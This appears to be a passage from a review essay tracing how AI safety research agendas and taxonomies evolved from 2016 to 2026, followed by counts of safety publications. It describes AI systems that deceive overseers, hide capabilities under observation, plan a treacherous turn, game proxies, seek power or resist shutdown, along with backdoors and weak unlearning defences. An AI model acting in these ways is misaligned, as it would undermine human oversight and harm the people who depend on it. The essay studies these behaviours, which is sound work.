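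Dafoe and colleagues wanted cooperation to join safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness as a recognised aim of AI research. They therefore treated cooperation as separate from safety, whereas Critch and Krueger treated many of the same problems as part of existential safety. A count of safety papers would include most research on cooperation under Critch and Krueger's scheme but not under Dafoe and colleagues'. Critch and Krueger thank Dafoe for comments on their draft, so the two groups did not reach the subject entirely independently. Researchers were still citing the cooperative agenda six years later, for example in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026).

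### The four headings of Unsolved Problems

Hendrycks and colleagues presented their 2021 list as a revised and expanded version of the 2016 one, with "the benefit of five years of hindsight". Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had co-written *Concrete Problems*. Amodei and colleagues sorted problems by where a fault came from, while Hendrycks and colleagues sorted them by what researchers can do about a hazard. Researchers can build models that withstand it (Robustness), help people notice it (Monitoring), give models better objectives (Alignment), or improve the safety of the setting in which people use models (Systemic Safety).

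The first three headings resemble the 2018 workshop's robustness, assurance and specification, and the fourth is new. This rule allows one fault to belong under several headings. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and compare their headings to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard has to get through every slice to do harm.

Robustness covers rare events and deliberate attacks. A car that recognises ordinary stop signs may still fail when the sign is on someone's shirt, or when a traffic officer is holding one upside down. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted tests to include much stranger situations than existing benchmarks did. They also thought research on attacks had become too narrow, because much of it assumed that an attacker could change an image only slightly. A criminal disguising malicious software does not care how different it looks as long as the detector misses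 it.

Hendrycks and colleagues' main example of a rare event is the flash crash, which Critch and Krueger had used to show what happens when programs with many different owners interact. Treating the crash as a robustness problem suggests stress-testing each program against unusual conditions, while treating it as an interaction problem suggests testing the programs together, because programs that each passed their own tests could still crash a market. Hendrycks and colleagues do call for test environments with feedback loops, but their robustness heading makes the need for joint testing easier to overlook.

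Much of the new material concerns monitoring. It includes anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model receives unusual input or when someone uses it in an unusual and perhaps malicious way. It also includes calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains on 70 per cent of those occasions, so its operators know how far to trust it. Honesty is a separate problem, because a model can give a worse answer than it is capable of, or a fluent explanation unrelated to how it reached its answer.

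The remaining problems under Monitoring concern hidden features of models. A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants during training and can set off later. A face-recognition system with a backdoor might open a door for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Emergent capabilities are abilities that a model's designers did not plan and may not notice. Larger versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could do arithmetic although nobody had trained them specifically for it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that some future abilities may be hard to find because models have an incentive to hide them. They mention simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" under observation, and Volkswagen's evasion of emissions tests.

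Under Alignment, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss what can go wrong with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people value. Systems tend to pursue clicks and viewing time because these are easier to measure than wellbeing. Even a good proxy can fail if a system games it or if pursuing it causes unintended damage. The researchers also worry that people may later decide they had the wrong values, and therefore propose systems that help with moral philosophy and suggest the philosophy olympiad as an early test.

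Systemic Safety has two projects, both of which use machine learning for protection. One is cyber-defence, such as software that detects intruders or repairs insecure code. The other is helping political and military leaders make better decisions, with systems that forecast events and point out neglected considerations. Hendrycks and colleagues note that nuclear weapons were reliable technology during the Cold War, but misunderstanding and political turmoil still brought them close to causing a catastrophe.

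### What changed from the 2016 list

The 2021 list kept most of the five problems from 2016 in some form and added several topics that the earlier authors had excluded.

| Topic in 2016 | Place in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Alignment, as unintended consequences |
| Reward hacking | Alignment, as proxy gaming |
| Scalable oversight | No heading; a remark under proxy gaming about checking claims that take people too long to verify |
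| Safe exploration | No heading; the closest is advice to build cautious agents that respect constraints |
| Distributional shift | Split between Robustness and Monitoring |
| Security (excluded) | Attacks, backdoors and cyber-defence |
| Abuse (excluded) | Part of anomaly detection and cyber-defence |
| Transparency (excluded) | No heading; some suggestions under Monitoring |
| Fairness, privacy and policy (excluded) | Still outside, as related areas |

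Hendrycks and colleagues say they concentrated on unsolved problems, but they do not explain why two of the original five lost their headings. Safe exploration may have lost its heading because it matters most for systems that learn by trial and error in the real world, and by 2021 much of the attention had moved to large models that learn from fixed collections of text and images. The loss of scalable oversight is harder to explain, because Leike and colleagues had made a broader version of it the centre of their agenda only three years earlier, and it had become more relevant as models began to write code and essays that take a long time to check.

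Interpretability is a clear case of a merger. Hendrycks and colleagues include inspecting models in their description of Monitoring, and suggest trying to predict what a model can do from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But interpretability is not among the headings, so a student looking through them for a thesis topic would not have found it.

Such gaps were easy to fill. The ML Safety website uses the same four headings, but its undated list puts transparency under Monitoring and adds cooperative AI to Systemic Safety. The paper had said only that cooperation "may emerge as a research area".

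The robot that carries rubbish to the window instead of the bin now fits under two headings, Robustness and Alignment. Under Robustness, Hendrycks and colleagues describe competent errors, such as a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight but chooses the wrong destination. Under Alignment, they warn that a system may pursue a different objective from the one its designers wrote down. Both passages cite the same 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on goals that arise during training. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore knew about the problem but did not give it its own heading, so anyone collecting research on it would have had to look under both.

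The flattering chatbot is easier to place, because Hendrycks and colleagues discuss systems that learn to win human approval by deceiving people, and treat this as proxy gaming. They suggest several defences listed under Monitoring, including anomaly detection and training for honesty. Two topics now also apply to the criminal who uses a model to break into company networks, although misuse still has no heading of its own. Anomaly detection might catch the criminal's requests to the model, and cyber-defence might protect the companies.

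### From external to systemic safety

When Hendrycks and colleagues announced the paper, they called the fourth heading External Safety and described it as research on "broader contextual risks to how ML systems are handled". In a later version, they renamed it Systemic Safety and defined it in the abstract as "reducing deployment hazards". They have since revised the abstract again, and it now defines Systemic Safety as "reducing systemic hazards" and Alignment as "reducing inherent model hazards" instead of "steering ML systems".

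The two projects under the fourth heading stayed the same, so the revisions changed the heading's scope more than its content. "External" suggests dangers that come from outside a model, such as a hacker who breaks into the computer it runs on. "Deployment hazards" could include almost anything that goes wrong once people start using a model. A systemic hazard can arise from a system as a whole even if every part works, so the term can include problems like the flash crash.

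The latest wording also makes the division simpler, separating hazards inherent in a model from those in the system around it. But "reducing systemic hazards" is almost a circular definition of systemic safety. A heading that broad is easy to extend but hard to use for counting papers, because two people could reasonably disagree about what belongs under it.

The authors also made smaller edits. They added power-seeking to a sentence about goals that might emerge in a system without anyone intending them, which had originally mentioned only self-preservation. They also removed a suggestion that machine learning could help find faults in software by generating unexpected inputs. They may have cut it because attackers can use that technique too, and the paper urges researchers to choose clearly defensive methods.

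### Writing for a sceptical audience

In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author published *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where human extinction was already a familiar subject. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which covers extinction and other permanent losses of humanity's potential. They explain in the post that *Unsolved Problems* was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk".

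Hendrycks and colleagues hint at existential risk when they emphasise long-term risks, compare severe AI accidents to Chernobyl, and discuss agents that deceive the people monitoring them. But they never argue that such agents could end human civilisation. They cite ARCHES as a commentary on safety research and on systems with several stakeholders, without mentioning that its subject is human extinction.

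The post covers many of the same problems and gives the missing reasons. It also rates each problem for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and lists objections to working on it. The largest change is to power-averseness, which means training models not to gain more power than they need. The paper covered this in part of one sentence, but the post gives it its own section and the top rating for both importance and neglectedness, because Hendrycks thought that misaligned, power-seeking systems could permanently disempower humanity.

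Honesty moved from Monitoring in the paper to Alignment in the post. The paper justifies honesty as a way to give operators a more accurate idea of what a model knows. The post adds that honesty helps to prevent a "treacherous turn", in which a model conceals its plans until people can no longer stop it.

Hendrycks excluded from the post problems where safety research could not avoid making models more capable in general, and therefore called for honest models rather than truthful ones. An honest model says only what it believes, but a truthful one must also be right, and training a model to be right more often makes it more capable.

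Leaving out extinction for the sake of an audience was not obviously dishonest. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote nothing false about their reasons, and most of the problems they listed are worth solving even if extinction is impossible. A company buying a face-recognition system, for example, does not want a backdoor in it, whatever it thinks about the long-term future. Critch and Krueger similarly called it "a feature, not a bug" that many principles of existential safety have concrete present-day counterparts.

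However, *Unsolved Problems* promises in its abstract to clarify the motivation for each problem, and for some problems it omits an important one. Other authors were more open about similar choices. Amodei and colleagues wrote that discussing accidents did not require invoking extreme scenarios. Critch and Krueger left out many present-day harms but wrote that this was not a judgement about the importance of those harms. Hendrycks and colleagues could have added a similar sentence with little risk of putting readers off. Without one, academics who read only the paper could not know that a motivation had been left out.

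Whether the omission was useful depends partly on whether academics were as unreceptive as Hendrycks believed. Critch and Krueger thought the association with science fiction deterred some of them. But they also cite a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent probability to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and 48 per cent wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI. The survey suggests that many researchers would have been willing to hear the argument, but it does not prove Hendrycks wrong, because researchers can hold these views and still think extinction has no place in a technical paper.

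Hendrycks was soon more open about existential risk. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika, discusses it throughout and describes it as the motivation for much work on AI safety. But they wrote the paper mainly for safety researchers, so it is weak evidence of how other academics would have reacted to such openness in 2021.

Power-averseness was the clearest loss. Few companies have a commercial reason to build a model that avoids gaining power, and the post itself raises the objection that no military would want one. Without the argument from existential risk, there was little to justify a section on the problem, so leaving out the argument probably meant leaving out the problem too. In 2022 Hendrycks wrote that only a handful of people were working on it. *Unsolved Problems* was less than a year old and cannot have caused that neglect, but including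 the problem might have reduced it. The space the paper gives to a problem is therefore a poor guide to how important its authors thought the problem was.

Critch and Krueger count poor discussion of existential risk as a danger in its own right, because people who cannot speak openly about a risk are less likely to judge it well. They compare this to climate scientists, who may have understated their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. They also warn that researchers who raise too many unreasonable alarms may be ignored when they raise reasonable ones. An author who leaves out extinction avoids being ignored for that reason, but also makes the subject seem a little stranger to the next author who wants to raise it.

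## The taxonomies of 2023 to 2026: language models, misuse and societal resilience

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model, in November 2022. Most earlier taxonomies had drawn their examples from robots, game-playing agents and image classifiers. Later taxonomies dealt with systems that millions of people already used, often for purposes the developers had not chosen. One model could write a school essay, a working program or a fraudulent email, which made it harder to study accidents while leaving misuse to others.

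### Eighteen challenges for language models

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, by Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), lists 18 problems and more than 200 research questions, each roughly the size of a graduate thesis. They argued that language models raise many problems that earlier lists, including *Concrete Problems* and ARCHES, had not discussed. Researchers later used the paper's headings to structure an expert survey.

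Seven of the challenges concern scientific understanding. For example, a model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, and nobody fully understands how. A model's strengths and weaknesses may also differ from a person's, so success on a hard exam is weak evidence that it can do something people find easy. Six challenges concern how developers train, test, interpret and secure models. The last five are sociotechnical: whose values a model should follow, malicious use, untrustworthy systems, economic disruption and weak governance.

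All six topics that Amodei and colleagues set aside in 2016 appear here. Transparency, security, abuse and policy are covered in their own challenges, while fairness and privacy are subsections of the challenge on untrustworthy systems. Jobs and inequality, which Russell and colleagues covered in 2015, also appear.

The test for inclusion had changed much less since 2016. Anwar and colleagues prioritized problems that were not speculative, were ready for research, and mattered for current and forthcoming models. By 2024 many more problems could pass it, because a student could study misuse by typing requests into a public chatbot. This fits the view that new capabilities change the taxonomies.

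Older interests also shaped the list. Its senior author, David Krueger, had co-written ARCHES, and one of the 18 challenges is that making a single agent safe does not make a group of agents safe. Agents might collude, for instance, or many products built on the same model might fail in the same way at the same time.

### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, described how Google DeepMind planned to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their example was a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They thought powerful systems could plausibly exist by 2030, so they preferred safety methods that developers could quickly add to existing training.

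Severe harm means an incident that significantly harms humanity, so a fatal crash by a self-driving car would not qualify. For ordinary harms, Shah and colleagues recommend releasing a technology in stages and fixing problems as they appear, but waiting for the first severe harm would be too dangerous.

They group risks by the kind of defence each needs, which depends largely on who, if anyone, has bad intentions.

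| Risk area | What happens | Example | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately causes harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker gets help with attacking critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | A model gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Yes |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing it | An agent overloads a power line that needed maintenance | No |
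| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact, and no single one is at fault | Institutions gradually hand political and economic control to AI | No |

The two exclusions have different reasons. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they think severe harm from them is unlikely. Testing and other ordinary safety engineering have made severe harm from human mistakes very rare. They expect the same methods to work for AI, but acknowledge that these might fail in military systems, which competition could push into use too early, and in scientific research, where an AI system might invent something dangerous without realising it.

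They leave out structural risks because each one needs its own solution, often a new norm or institution, which a developer is badly placed to provide. That reason has little to do with how bad the harm would be. Their examples range from AI companions that distract people from real relationships to humanity's gradual loss of control, and include the ethical questions that conscious AI systems would raise.

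Shah and colleagues cover misuse, which Amodei and colleagues excluded in 2016, but they exclude accidents that the system did not foresee, which the 2016 paper covered. In the DeepMind scheme, the cleaning robot that tries a wet mop on an electrical socket has made a mistake and is out of scope, regardless of how severe the harm is.

The flash crash of 2010 would be a structural risk, since it came from the interaction of many firms' programs. Critch and Krueger were concerned with failures involving several people and several systems, and Shah and colleagues say in a footnote that most harms from these would also be structural. Their co-author Allan Dafoe had proposed cooperative AI as a field in 2020, so they were aware of the subject.

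In this scheme, the failure of the robot that carries rubbish to the window finally has a name, goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when a system learns an unintended goal that fits its training data but leads to bad results in new situations. It is one of two sources of misalignment. The other is specification gaming, which is close to reward hacking. Shah and colleagues define "knowing" very broadly, to include anything a researcher could in principle predict from the model's internal activity, so a robot that has learned to prefer windows counts as misaligned and not merely mistaken.

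Shah and colleagues worry most that both sources could combine. A system might learn a long-term goal that people do not want, understand that it is unwanted, and behave well until it can escape human control. They consider specification gaming very common and the necessary planning ability very likely to arise. They are least sure that goal misgeneralisation will produce unwanted long-term goals. Nobody had yet observed this, so they rate it anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

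Later taxonomies include some previously excluded topics almost in passing. Shah and colleagues' examples of misalignment include software that disproportionately rejects loan applicants from minority groups, which in 2016 counted as a fairness problem. Their chapter on misuse also has a short section on "societal readiness", with proposals such as checking wastewater for signs of a new pandemic and quickly repairing software in critical infrastructure. Because it is about misuse, the section covers preparation for attacks but not for accidents.

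### Sorting risks by the kind of harm

Governments had meanwhile backed a different way of dividing AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that people can use or adapt for many tasks. Its three categories are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both loss of control and ordinary unreliability, which DeepMind separates into misalignment and mistakes. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from the wide adoption of AI.

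"Systemic" therefore has a different meaning in Bengio's scheme than it had for Hendrycks and colleagues, whose Systemic Safety heading consisted of cyber-defence and better decision-making. An attack on a hospital with insecure software is malicious use in Bengio's scheme, but Hendrycks and colleagues classed research to prevent such an attack as systemic safety. A search for papers on "systemic" AI safety will return a mixture of the two senses.

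The three categories are easy for a minister to understand but give a researcher little guidance. For example, a researcher who knows that loss of control is classed as a malfunction still does not know what experiment to run. Participants at two meetings in Singapore tried to turn the evidence into a research agenda.

### The Singapore Consensus of 2025

In April 2025, more than 100 researchers, company employees and officials from 11 countries commented on a draft list of research priorities, which became *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). The paper started from Bengio's report and named 13 other sources. These included Anwar and colleagues and agendas from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not *Concrete Problems*.

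Tegmark and colleagues wanted to record points of broad agreement, so a problem that only a few people considered important was unlikely to be included. Their list is therefore a good guide to what the field thought in 2025, but it is unlikely to have started any line of research.

The three categories correspond to stages of work. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it does it. Control covers monitoring a finished system and intervening when something goes wrong. The boundaries depend on what counts as the system. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons can count as part of the system's design or as a control around it.

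This structure is closer to the 2015 list than to *Concrete Problems*. Tegmark and colleagues reuse Russell and colleagues' distinction between verification and validity, and both lists have control as a heading. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, because Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark helped write the 2015 list and sat on the planning committee for the later one.

Sorting by stage spreads some problems across several sections. Misuse, for example, comes up throughout the document but has no heading of its own. One case is a criminal who uses a model to break into company networks. Under risk assessment, researchers would run an "uplift study", comparing how well people carry out an attack with and without the model. Under development, they would train the model to resist requests for help with hacking or remove its knowledge of the subject. Under control, they would look for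 suspicious users.

Tegmark and colleagues exclude research on AI policy, though they stress that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient. They also focus mainly on general-purpose systems, which leaves little room for the office-cleaning robot of 2016 or a program that only assesses loans.

The last subsection of the section on control covered societal resilience in a single paragraph. It called for stronger economic, biological and information security, quick coordination after incidents, and research on how institutions might adapt if people came to recognise AI systems as autonomous entities.

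### The fourth area in 2026

A second meeting followed in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, and Casper and Mindermann led the writing of the new edition. The new edition makes societal resilience a fourth area, equal in rank to risk assessment, development and control. They made this change because, in their view, a growing number of incidents from both misuse and malfunction had shown that efforts to prevent harm were not enough.

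The new area includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, repairing vulnerable software faster, and teaching the public to recognise scams and fake content. Casper and Mindermann also want rival companies and countries to share reports of serious incidents, as competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. A new section covers infrastructure for AI agents, such as credentials that identify an agent and systems that record its reputation.

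Some of this material had only moved between categories. In 2025, control included watermarks for AI-generated images, methods for tracing a model's origin, and monitoring users for signs of misuse. All three are now part of societal resilience. Research on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer moved from interpretability to control. The same set of papers would therefore show more work on resilience and less on interpretability when sorted by the 2026 edition than by the 2025 edition.

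An introductory note for policymakers regroups the priorities by danger. Three of its seven groups show how far the boundary had moved since 2016.

The first is child safety and image-based abuse, including "nudification", which means using AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nude ones. Casper and Mindermann recommend removing abusive images from training data, removing models' ability to produce them, and developing better detection methods. Unusually for a research agenda, they call the science "comparatively mature" and say that the main obstacles are standardisation and adoption. Listing this problem is therefore partly an appeal to companies, since improving a detector achieves little if nobody installs it.

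The second group concerns mental health. Tegmark and colleagues mentioned it in 2025 as one of many things that trials with real users could measure. A year later it was a priority, with calls to measure flattery before release, introduce products gradually as in clinical trials, and identify vulnerable users. Casper and Mindermann link flattery by chatbots to mental health crises and suicide, although systems that only give advice had seemed relatively harmless in 2016.

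The third is open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Their developers cannot monitor how people use them, and users can switch off any external filter. Developers therefore have to build any protection into the model itself, and it has to survive further training by someone who wants to remove it. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability.

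Such protection was weak but improving. In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues reported that dozens of steps of further training could often undo the best techniques. By 2026, according to Casper and Mindermann, the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge withstood several hundred steps, still very few for a determined attacker. Filtering the original training data worked better. In one experiment, removing text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning that material as methods applied after training did.

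Open-weight models are the clearest argument for the fourth area. If a developer cannot take back a dangerous model or reliably limit its use, the remaining defence is to make attacks less damaging. The argument is weaker for closed models. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents, and in those cases the problem was that companies had not used the methods.

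### What the 2026 edition excludes and drops

Casper and Mindermann keep both exclusions from 2025 and say more explicitly that narrow systems such as self-driving cars are out of scope. The other exclusion, policy research, is harder to reconcile with the new area, because they ask for institutions that would penalise unacceptable behaviour by AI agents and for governments to prepare for terrorism that uses AI. In practice they seem to exclude the question of which laws to pass but include many of the tools those laws would need.

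Other subjects disappeared without explanation. The 2025 edition had a paragraph on corrigibility (techniques to ensure that a powerful system lets an authorised person change its goals or shut it down) and agent foundations (the theory of how idealised agents would reason and behave). The main 2026 report has no such paragraph. It treats resistance to shutdown as something to measure during risk assessment, while a companion report on agents includes "interruptibility" among its ten principles. This shifts attention from designing systems that accept correction to detecting and stopping systems that do not.

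Shah and colleagues offer a possible reason. They classed agent foundations among the research bets that would take longer to produce results and left it out of their own plan, though they thought it worth funding. Casper and Mindermann were updating their priorities after one year, and a subject that might need ten years to produce anything useful is easy to overlook in that kind of revision.

The heading for model organisms also disappeared. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately make faulty, for example by planting a backdoor, to test whether safety methods can find the fault. In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues had cited a survey that found too little work in this area. A year is a short time to close such a gap, so the loss of the heading is not good evidence that the gap had closed.

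### Thirteen problems in seven taxonomies

The table below compares seven taxonomies that list separate problems. It omits ARCHES, whose entries are research directions that often address several problems, and the 2018 agenda of Leike and colleagues, who deliberately merged most of these problems into one.

"Own" means that a problem has its own entry, possibly under another name, at the level where a document lists its separate topics, such as the five problems of 2016, the 18 challenges of 2024 or the numbered subsections of the Singapore reports. "Inside" means that the problem falls under a broader entry. "Excluded" means that the document explicitly leaves the problem out, and "absent" means that the problem has no clear place in it.

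| Problem | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Anwar and colleagues, 2024 | Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Tegmark and colleagues, 2025 | Casper and Mindermann, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Own | Own | Own | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Reward hacking | Own | Own | Own | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
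| Oversight of work that is hard to check | Own | Own | Inside | Inside | Own | Inside | Inside |
| Safe exploration | Own | Absent | Inside | Inside | Excluded | Absent | Absent |
| Distributional shift | Own | Own | Own | Inside | Own | Own | Inside |
| Wrong goal from a correct objective | Absent | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Resisting shutdown or correction | Inside | Own | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
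| Interpretability | Excluded | Inside | Inside | Own | Own | Own | Inside |
| Misuse | Excluded | Absent | Inside | Own | Own | Inside | Inside |
| Several interacting systems | Absent | Absent | Inside | Own | Excluded | Inside | Own |
| Fairness | Excluded | Absent | Excluded | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Policy | Excluded | Absent | Excluded | Own | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Societal resilience | Absent | Absent | Inside | Inside | Inside | Own | Own |

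Misuse was difficult to code for the 2024 paper. Anwar and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to contribute to "unplanned, undesirable harms", and say that this definition does not consider intentional harm. Taken literally, that is a stated exclusion of misuse. Yet one of their 18 challenges is malicious use, with subsections on cybersecurity, surveillance, warfare and biological weapons. Misuse is better marked "Own", because a student or funder looking for problems to work on would use the headings and might never notice the definition.

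Societal resilience in 2025 was the other hard case. Tegmark and colleagues gave it a one-paragraph numbered subsection, which gets the same mark as the full chapter it received a year later. Shah and colleagues wrote about as much on societal readiness, but only as a defence against misuse, so theirs counts as "inside". A stricter coder could require more than a paragraph and date the arrival of societal resilience to 2026, which would move the starting point of any before-and-after comparison by a year.

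Misuse, interacting systems and societal resilience had no entry in either list from 2016, but each has had at least one since 2024. Interpretability was excluded at first and later got its own entry. The 2026 edition combines it with behavioural studies of models under the heading "Understanding system behavior and cognition". Casper and Mindermann doubt how much practical value interpretability adds to simpler methods.

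Safe exploration is the topic that most clearly dropped out. Its mark for 2024 is generous, since the nearest topic is agents that keep learning during use. The Singapore reports discuss limits on agents, such as confining them to a controlled environment, but these limits restrict what a finished agent can do, not how it learns.

Fairness and the learning of a wrong goal from a correct objective never had their own entries in the taxonomies. The omission may have done little harm to fairness, which has a large research community elsewhere. Omitting the second problem is more surprising, because Shah and colleagues consider it one of only two sources of misalignment. It is hard to separate from other problems because it looks like distributional shift when it appears, its effects resemble those of a bad objective, and finding it looks like a task for interpretability.

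By 2026 none of the five problems from *Concrete Problems* had its own entry, though four remained inside others. This doesn't show that the field had lost interest in them. *Concrete Problems* sorted problems by type of fault, whereas the *Singapore Consensus* sorted them by stage of work, and reward hacking can occur at any stage. Casper and Mindermann report that systems finding loopholes in tests had become a leading concern among test designers.

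Length also distorts the comparison. Anwar and colleagues had about 100 pages and could mention almost everything, so a topic was much more likely to be labelled "inside" in 2024 than in 2016. Changes from "excluded" to "own" are more reliable, because each requires two deliberate decisions by authors. Interpretability, misuse and policy all made that change between 2016 and 2024, but every later list in the table excludes policy.

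The seven columns are not independent judgements, because some people worked on more than one of the taxonomies. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote the 2016 and 2021 lists and contributed to the 2025 Singapore report. Dan Hendrycks contributed to both Singapore reports, and Stephen Casper helped to write both of them and the 2024 list. When a problem appears in several taxonomies, the same few people may have included it each time.

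## What publication counts and citation networks show

Publications are the fullest public record of what safety researchers have studied. Research on AI safety began to increase noticeably in 2015, a year before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and has grown quickly since. The groups that have counted safety papers disagree about how many exist and which problems they address, mostly because each group defined the field differently.

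### Before and after the 2016 list

Most counts begin in 2018 or later, too late to show whether research on the problems named in 2016 grew faster than research on those left out. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) covers all of the 2010s. It uses CSET's map of scientific literature, which groups papers into clusters based on their citations to one another.

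The researchers looked for clusters of papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns from people what its objective should be. They picked out clusters where at least 5 per cent of papers contained keywords such as "adversarial example" or "human feedback", then read samples of titles and abstracts and dropped any cluster where less than 40 per cent of the sample seemed relevant. The eight remaining clusters held 15,197 papers. The AI clusters on the same map held more than 1.9 million, so safety may have made up less than 1 per cent of AI research.

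| Area | Papers | Growth | Most-cited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | Almost none before 2014, slow from 2015, very fast from about 2017 | Two papers on adversarial examples, from 2014 and 2015 |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | Fast in the second half of the 2010s | A 2014 paper on what happens inside image-recognition networks |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | Less sudden, with more papers in earlier years | A 2009 review of robots that learn from demonstrations |

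The largest of the eight clusters, with 4,406 papers, is almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model fail. In one well-known case, researchers changed a photograph of a school bus so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a model labelled it an ostrich.

Attacks of this kind are a security problem, and Amodei and colleagues left both security and transparency out of their five problems in 2016. The two areas that grew fastest were therefore both outside their list. Reward learning, the closest of the three to the listed problem of scalable oversight, grew less. If the list had been the main influence on researchers, its own problems should have grown fastest.

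The growth has simpler explanations. The papers that introduced adversarial examples had appeared by 2015, and thousands of researchers later cited them. Toner and Acharya also suggest that a 2016 European privacy law encouraged interpretability research in Europe, because it might require companies to explain automated decisions.

The comparison covers only part of the 2016 list. Toner and Acharya did not search for "distributional shift", because researchers in many areas of machine learning use the term. None of their three categories covered side effects. They searched for "safe exploration", but none of the clusters they found was mainly about it.

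The same map gives some evidence of how researchers used *Concrete Problems*. Toner and Acharya found the paper outside the eight technical clusters, in a separate cluster of 1,268 papers about the future of AI, which mixes philosophy, superintelligence and public opinion with a small amount of technical work. This placement is odd because *Concrete Problems* aimed to get away from speculation. It was the second most-cited publication in the cluster, after Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* and ahead of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

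Many authors probably cited the 2016 list to explain why safety matters, then built their experiments on technical papers. But the map places each paper in only one cluster, so a paper on adversarial examples may cite the list too. Google Scholar has recorded more than 3,600 citations of Amodei and colleagues, but someone would have to read the citing passages to learn how many authors took an experiment from the list and how many only mentioned it in their introduction. Toner and Acharya identified their clusters before *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* appeared, so their map doesn't show how researchers cite the 2021 list.

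Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, examined a much smaller set of papers more closely. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers linked by citation to 11 influential works, including the lists of 2015 and 2016. They read the 2,783 results and kept 383, dropping papers that were not motivated by safety or that applied only to one narrow use.

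They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as mislabeled pictures in a classifier's training data. Lack of monitoring came next, followed by badly specified systems. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which covers agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and theoretical arguments about extinction.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary engineering safety, such as aircraft safety. They argue that presenting it as a project to prevent extinction discourages researchers who would otherwise contribute. Their evidence shows that safety research is broad, but the proportions depend on how they searched. "Robust" is a common word in papers about noisy data, so using it as one of three search terms probably enlarged that group. They also acknowledge that they missed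 most preprints and online discussion, where people more often write about extinction.

### Conference papers from 2020 to 2025

The most detailed count of recent work is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026). They collected the 69,290 papers with usable abstracts that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, three cover language processing and three cover ethics.

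A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI ethics, AI safety, reliability, or general machine learning. The reliability class covered robustness and explanation for narrow systems. A second model, with longer instructions, then reviewed the 8,374 papers in the ethics and safety classes and removed those where safety or ethics was only a side issue. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

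The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. The sharpest rise was from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of the total throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

This timing fits the arrival of chatbots better than the publication of a taxonomy. *Unsolved Problems* appeared in September 2021, so research it inspired should have begun reaching conferences in 2022. Silva and Oduro found only 126 safety papers from 2021 and 2022 combined. The steep rise began more than a year after the release of ChatGPT, which is roughly how long it takes to do a study and get it into a conference.

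Other researchers have found similar growth. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, also used a language model to classify abstracts. It found that safety's share rose from 0.3 to 8.3 per cent at three of the same conferences between 2019 and 2026. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) lists safety and controllability among the subjects that AI research moved towards between 2020 and 2025.

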